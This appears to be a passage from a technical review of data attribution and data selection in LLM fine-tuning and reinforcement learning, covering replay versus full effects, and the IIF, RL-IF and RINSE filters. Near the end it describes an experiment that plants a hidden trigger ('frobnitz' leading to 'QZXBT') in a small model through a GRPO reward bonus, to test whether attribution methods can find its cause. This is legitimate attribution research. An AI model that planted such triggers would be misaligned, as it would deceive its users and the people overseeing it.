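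Looking more steps ahead would not help here if the query stayed the same, because $b$ does not affect the current loss at any horizon. Adding some examples of likely future tasks to the query would fix this.

In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) report this kind of harm over a sequence of tasks such as mathematics, code and safety. One of their selectors prioritised examples with large gradients, or with gradients similar to the current batch's.

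| | Random selection | Gradient selection |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the current task | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| Early learning on the next task | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Points lost on earlier tasks | 4.8 | 9.4 |

The gradient selector had the best current score of the seven methods tested and the worst results on later and earlier tasks. This is weak evidence, though. The paper describes the model only as an "8B-class open LLM" and lists candidate datasets without saying which ones it used. It also refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics", so it is unclear whether the researchers fine-tuned a real model or simulated the process. They didn't test LESS or GREATS.

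Yang and colleagues accept that choosing data for immediate gain can be right if nobody will update the model again, or if the next task is close to the current one. In their experiments, this did the most harm when consecutive tasks had little in common, and it could help when the tasks were related.

Other results suggest that the harm can be avoided. MATES chose data for its effect on a single word-prediction task, yet the 1-billion-parameter model trained on that data did better on all nine other tasks than one trained on randomly chosen data. MATES also sampled with some randomness and refreshed its scores, which may have kept its data varied. The early-selection experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues also suggests that gains from choosing data by immediate gradient match can last.

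Discarding examples altogether may be part of the risk. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* argues that fixed selection before training often throws away useful variety, and that adjusting the weights of examples during training generalises better. Reweighting can raise an example's weight again if the example becomes useful later in training, which isn't possible once it has been removed.

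## What changes when the model produces its own training data?

The methods described so far assume that removing one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data. For instance, a language model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. An example therefore affects the final model both directly, by changing its parameters, and indirectly, because the changed parameters alter the data the model produces later.

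Suppose a model solves problems with either algebra or a diagram, and both methods always work. The model starts by using each half the time, and every success makes the method it used 20 percentage points more likely. Over two rounds, it happens to use algebra both times, so its probability of using algebra rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%.

Even perfect unrolling of this run gives the first record an effect of only 20 points, because it keeps the second success with algebra in the data. With that success kept, removing the first record lowers the final probability of algebra from 90% to 70%. The full effect is 28 points, because the first record also makes the model more likely to use algebra in the second round. Without the first record, the model would have had a 50% chance of using algebra in that round and finishing at 70%, and a 50% chance of drawing a diagram and finishing at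 30%, for an average of 50%. With it, the model finishes at 90% seven times in ten and at 50% three times in ten, for an average of 78%.

### Replaying the data or collecting it again

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Amit Rege calls the 20-point figure a replay effect. To get the full effect, Rege keeps everything up to and including the example, then lets the model collect new data from that point, once with the example's update and once without it.

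Let $c$ stand for one possible set of later data, $p(c)$ for its probability and $F(c)$ for the final result, here the probability of choosing algebra. Primes mark the same quantities without the example's update. The full effect then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_c p(c)F(c) - \sum_c p'(c)F'(c) = \sum_c p(c)\big[F(c) - F'(c)\big] + \sum_c \big[p(c) - p'(c)\big]F'(c)$$

The first sum on the right is the average replay effect, 20 points in the example. The second sum comes from the change in the data and equals 0.2 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 = 8 points. The second sum is zero in training on a fixed dataset, because $p$ and $p'$ are the same.

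Rege derives a similar formula for small changes in an example's weight, and proves that no amount of replaying can recover the missing part. The proof uses a family of environments in which the second round produces a 0 or a 1, and that number alone determines the final result. In the original run, 0 and 1 are equally likely in every environment. Replay gives an effect of zero because it keeps the number fixed. But changing the learner shifts the chance of a 1 by a different amount in each environment, so the example's true effect can be any value, positive or negative.

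### When replay has the wrong sign

Rege also proves that replay can make a helpful example look harmful. The proof uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The learner divides each reward by the probability it had of choosing that machine, so a win on a machine it rarely picks changes its behaviour more.

Suppose both machines always pay (in the proof, one pays only almost always). The learner starts with a 25% chance of picking the left machine, picks it and wins, which raises the chance to 50%. The table shows that chance after one more round, with a large learning rate of 1.5.

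| Second choice | With the first win | Without the first win |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Right | 4.7% | 4.3% |

In replay, the first win lowers the final chance by 4 points if the second choice was left and raises it by 0.4 points if it was right, an average fall of 1.8 points. But the first win also doubled the chance that the second choice would be left. When we include this effect, the average final chance is 50% with the first win and 28% without it, so the first win raised it by 22 points.

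Rege's informal explanation of this result is that the learner switches because its first choice earns nothing. That can't be right, because a reward of zero changes nothing under the paper's update rule. The proof uses a first reward of 1.

Such reversals need large steps. Rege proves that if the learner's probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and the full effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate. An example's effect shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so replay is a good approximation when the rate is low enough. But the bound on the gap also grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so it guarantees little about long runs.

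### Recovering the missing effect from records

We can determine the full effect from records if the learner influences later data only through its choices and we know how likely it was to make each choice. The problems and rewards may depend on earlier events, but not directly on the learner's parameters. We also need to know the update rule and be able to evaluate the final model.

We can then replay each later sequence without the example and weight the result by how much more or less likely the sequence would have been. With $a_s$ as the choice in round $s$ and $x_s$ as the situation the learner faced, the weight is

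$$\prod_{s} \frac{\pi'_s(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where $\pi_s$ gives the original learner's probabilities and $\pi'_s$ those of the learner that skipped the example. In the algebra example, second rounds with algebra get a weight of 0.5/0.7 and those with a diagram get 0.5/0.3. The weighted average of the replayed results is 50%, the correct figure.

The method also requires overlap, meaning that the original learner must have been able to produce any sequence the changed learner could. If the first success had made the model certain to use algebra, there would be no record of what happens after it uses a diagram.

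A language model that answers a fixed list of problems, graded by a fixed program, should meet the condition on choices. It would not meet the condition if some unknown process picked harder problems as the model's parameters changed. Rege proves that in that case the effect can't be determined from records alone.

Even where the theorem applies, one training log is not enough, because the theorem assumes we know the probabilities of all the sequences that could follow the example, and a log contains only one of those sequences. Estimating the average would take many runs that branch from the same point. The weights can also become extreme. If 1,000 later choices each became 1% more likely, their sequence would get a weight of about 21,000, and a few such sequences would dominate the average.

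### Scoring and filtering within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* by scoring records within a single round, where the data are already fixed. They argue that influence is hard to follow across rounds because the random sampling of new data has no gradient, and errors from ignoring the sampling may compound.

They work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of records, trains on it several times and then collects a new one. Each record includes an advantage estimate, which says how much better an action was than the model's average action in the same situation. The query rises when better-than-average actions become more likely, and it reuses the round's own records, so it needs no separate test data. The filter, called IIF, repeats four steps:

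1. Collect a batch of records with the current model.
2. Score each record by the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient, as in TracIn, but only at the parameters from the start of the round.
3. Discard a chosen share of the records with negative scores, starting with the worst.
4. Train on the rest.

On six games and control tasks, IIF matched ordinary PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while discarding records at random made training worse. Hu and colleagues discarded 6.25% to 50% of the records with negative scores, choosing the best share for each task. This tuning may make the gains look somewhat larger than a new user would get. Discarding all the records with negative scores was often worse.

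IIF was also used to train GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. IIF removed about half the records, which cut the time per round from 88 seconds to 45. The model also needed fewer rounds, so total training time fell by about three quarters.

In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a small grid without falling into holes, the worst-scoring records often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, such as a positive estimate for moving away from the goal. As in the search for wrong labels, the filter may help mainly by removing misleading feedback. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

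*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applied a similar filter to reasoning in language models, with human-preferred solutions as the query. In all 15 combinations of model and test in the main results, the filter raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points over PPO. But the filter uses those solutions at every round and ordinary PPO does not, so some of the gain may come from the extra guidance.

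### Following effects across rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the scores by unrolling training over several rounds and adding a term for how the changed model would alter its later data. The researchers tested the estimates with and without this term by removing records, retraining, and letting the retrained model collect its own data for the next round.

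The first two tasks in the table involve simulated walking robots, and their score is the LDS. For FrozenLake, the score is the Pearson correlation with the effect of removing single records.

| Task | TracIn | Unrolling, data held fixed | Unrolling, data allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| FrozenLake | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.687 |

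Unrolling helped on both robots, but the term for changing data added almost nothing. On FrozenLake, this term raised the correlation considerably. Without it, unrolling did slightly worse than TracIn. The learning rate there was 50 times higher than for the robots, which fits Rege's result about small steps. The FrozenLake comparison is uncertain because the two lower correlations have standard errors of about 0.16. All these tests covered only two rounds, so they don't show how much the changing data matter over a long run.

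Liu and colleagues also built a filter, RINSE, that trains for up to five rounds, scores all the records while holding the later data fixed, then goes back and retrains without the worst ones. RINSE matched PPO's performance with 43% fewer records on average, and it needed fewer than IIF on all six tasks. One reason may be that some records look harmful within their own round but help later, as Liu and colleagues found in a spacecraft-landing game. But training twice takes time, and on Ant and FrozenLake, RINSE took slightly longer than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

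### Finding the answers that taught a behaviour

A filter can improve training without identifying which records taught the model a particular behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, where a "rollout" is one answer the model wrote during training, Nautiyal tested this by planting a behaviour with a known cause. The aim was to make Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".

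The model first trained on ten examples of the pairing for 200 steps. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the answers could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should pick out the answers that earned the bonus, because in a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus answers made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

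Nautiyal ranked all the answers by several gradient scores, including TracInCP, and selected the top-ranked ones, taking as many as had earned the bonus. Across three runs, 38% to 42% of those selected had earned the bonus, 4.1 to 4.9 times as many as expected by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, without any query, found 4.2 to 4.5 times as many as chance, and did at least as well as the best of the other scores in two of the three runs.

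If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, their gradient under GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained bonus answers tended to have larger gradients. The scores identified the steps that trained the model but not the answers that carried the behaviour. Among the early steps where the model learned anything, every method was within 0.03 of chance, including a random ranking.

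This part of the experiment could hardly have turned out differently, because Nautiyal saved one gradient per step, so every answer in a step got the same score. Even perfect step scores would have beaten chance by only about 0.11.

A further test used a separate gradient for each answer. The training logs didn't contain the answers' text, so Nautiyal had the partly trained model write new ones and checked whether the scores ranked those with "QZXBT" above others to the same prompt. Fluency, measured by the probability the model gave its own words, did at least as well as every gradient score. Corrected for fluency, gradient direction had an AUC of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When the second model wrote a fresh set of answers, the AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, so the result could change between sets of answers from the same model.

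The model had never been trained on the new answers, so this test shows whether scores can be used to recognise a behaviour, not whether they can be used to find its cause. It is still a useful warning about results from a single run. Nautiyal recommends repeating such tests over several runs and sets of answers, and comparing every method with gradient size and fluency.

Scoring individual words may work better than scoring whole answers. In all three runs, the gradient for "QZXBT" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a query built from places where the model had used the word. With a query that put the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was near zero or negative. Averaging the gradient over all the words in a long answer may therefore lose much of the signal. A behaviour such as flattery would be a harder test, because no single word identifies it.
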